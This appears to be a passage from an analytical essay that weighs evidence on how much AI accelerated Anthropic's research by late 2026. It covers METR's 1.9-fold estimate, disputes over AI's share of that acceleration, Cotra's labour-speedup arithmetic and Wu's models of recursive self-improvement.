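Other evidence about research speed is poor. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its case about automated research. METR thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way the company had framed it. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI could do all of it.

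A capability index measures the results of research, so it doesn't rely on researchers' own sense of how productive they are. But a steeper slope doesn't show why progress sped up. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the model on the existing trend of the public ECI. He thought AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

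#### METR's assessment

METR had much better access for its next attempt, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was published on 5 November and draws on internal data and staff interviews. It is the source of the 1.9-fold figure for the acceleration in Anthropic's index since October 2025. Using other evidence as well, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this broader estimate.

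The estimate doesn't depend mainly on unreleased models. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had already given a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models. Naam also points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period. A company that starts behind can improve faster than before even if the frontier keeps advancing at the same rate.

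The ratio of 1.9 may overstate how close progress is to the policy's threshold of 2. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR compares it with a period when growth may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 20% higher than in that period, the ratio would be about 1.6. The ratio would also be too high if the same improvement in capability added more points at the top of the index's scale than lower down.

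Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic's redactions make the matter hard for readers to settle, and METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

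Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying details of the speed-up could help other developers go faster too, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

#### How much of it came from AI

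METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

AI's share of a speedup matters as much as the size of the speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the rate to 1.45 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by about 1.3.

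The main alternative explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic put more resources into research. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which

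$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is human or AI research labour, and $C$ is the computing power available for research. Doubling the rate of software progress with $C$ unchanged would require labour to become about 3.5 times as productive. If Anthropic also doubled $C$, doubling labour would be enough. After allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

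I think this is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure, but it doesn't show that AI was unimportant. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI could use it, AI was an indirect cause of that part too. So the disagreement is partly about which causes to credit, and better measurements wouldn't settle that.

The choice also affects how accurate an earlier forecast appears. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is much too low if we use METR's share but about right if we use Tadepalli's.

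#### From the slope to a forecast

Cotra argues that a twofold acceleration implies a much larger change in how quickly researchers work. A model's capabilities depend on both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to account for a share $s$ of the growth in capabilities, and training compute keeps growing at the same pace as before. Total growth doubles only if progress in algorithms speeds up by a factor of

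$$k = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

That factor is 3 if the share was half and 2.5 if it was two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range. She widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution. She then assumes that labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, so labour must speed up by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. Since new ideas get harder to find as research advances, she guesses that the current figure is around 10.

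Anthropic's staff gave a similar average of about 12 in informal polls. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. If Anthropic also expanded its computing power for research, as Tadepalli argues, the necessary speed-up in labour would be smaller.

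Cotra's estimate is a rough check on Lifland's forecast of a fivefold speed-up in algorithms. A factor of 2 to 3 in October 2026 would be about halfway to fivefold with two years left, although Cotra's estimate covers only one company and uses a slightly different baseline.

It also fits some of the sceptics' expectations. Researchers at Anthropic use AI mostly as an assistant, and according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Benson-Tilsen had allowed that such help might speed up the research that matters, but doubted that it would more than double the pace. METR's estimate is close to that limit, but it concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether researchers are finding the kind of idea he thinks is missing.

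Cotra writes that naively extrapolating the acceleration, with each speed-up helping to produce the next, implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and wasn't confident.

Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reaches a more cautious conclusion. In her models, the outcome depends on how strongly each step in a loop affects the next. For example, if a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 6%, and 10% more output improves AI by 5%, the first improvement leads to another of 3%, then one of 0.9%, and so on. The improvements total about 14% before the effect runs out. The loop sustains itself only if each round is at least as large as the last. Wu's rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops weren't yet strong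 enough to sustain themselves in September 2026, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

She also warns that AI might get better at optimising benchmarks for AI research without improving at a broader range of valuable work. Anthropic's index could keep accelerating even then. If the index's slope doubled again by late 2027, that would support Cotra's extrapolation as a forecast of the index, but showing that other abilities had kept up would require evidence from outside the tests.
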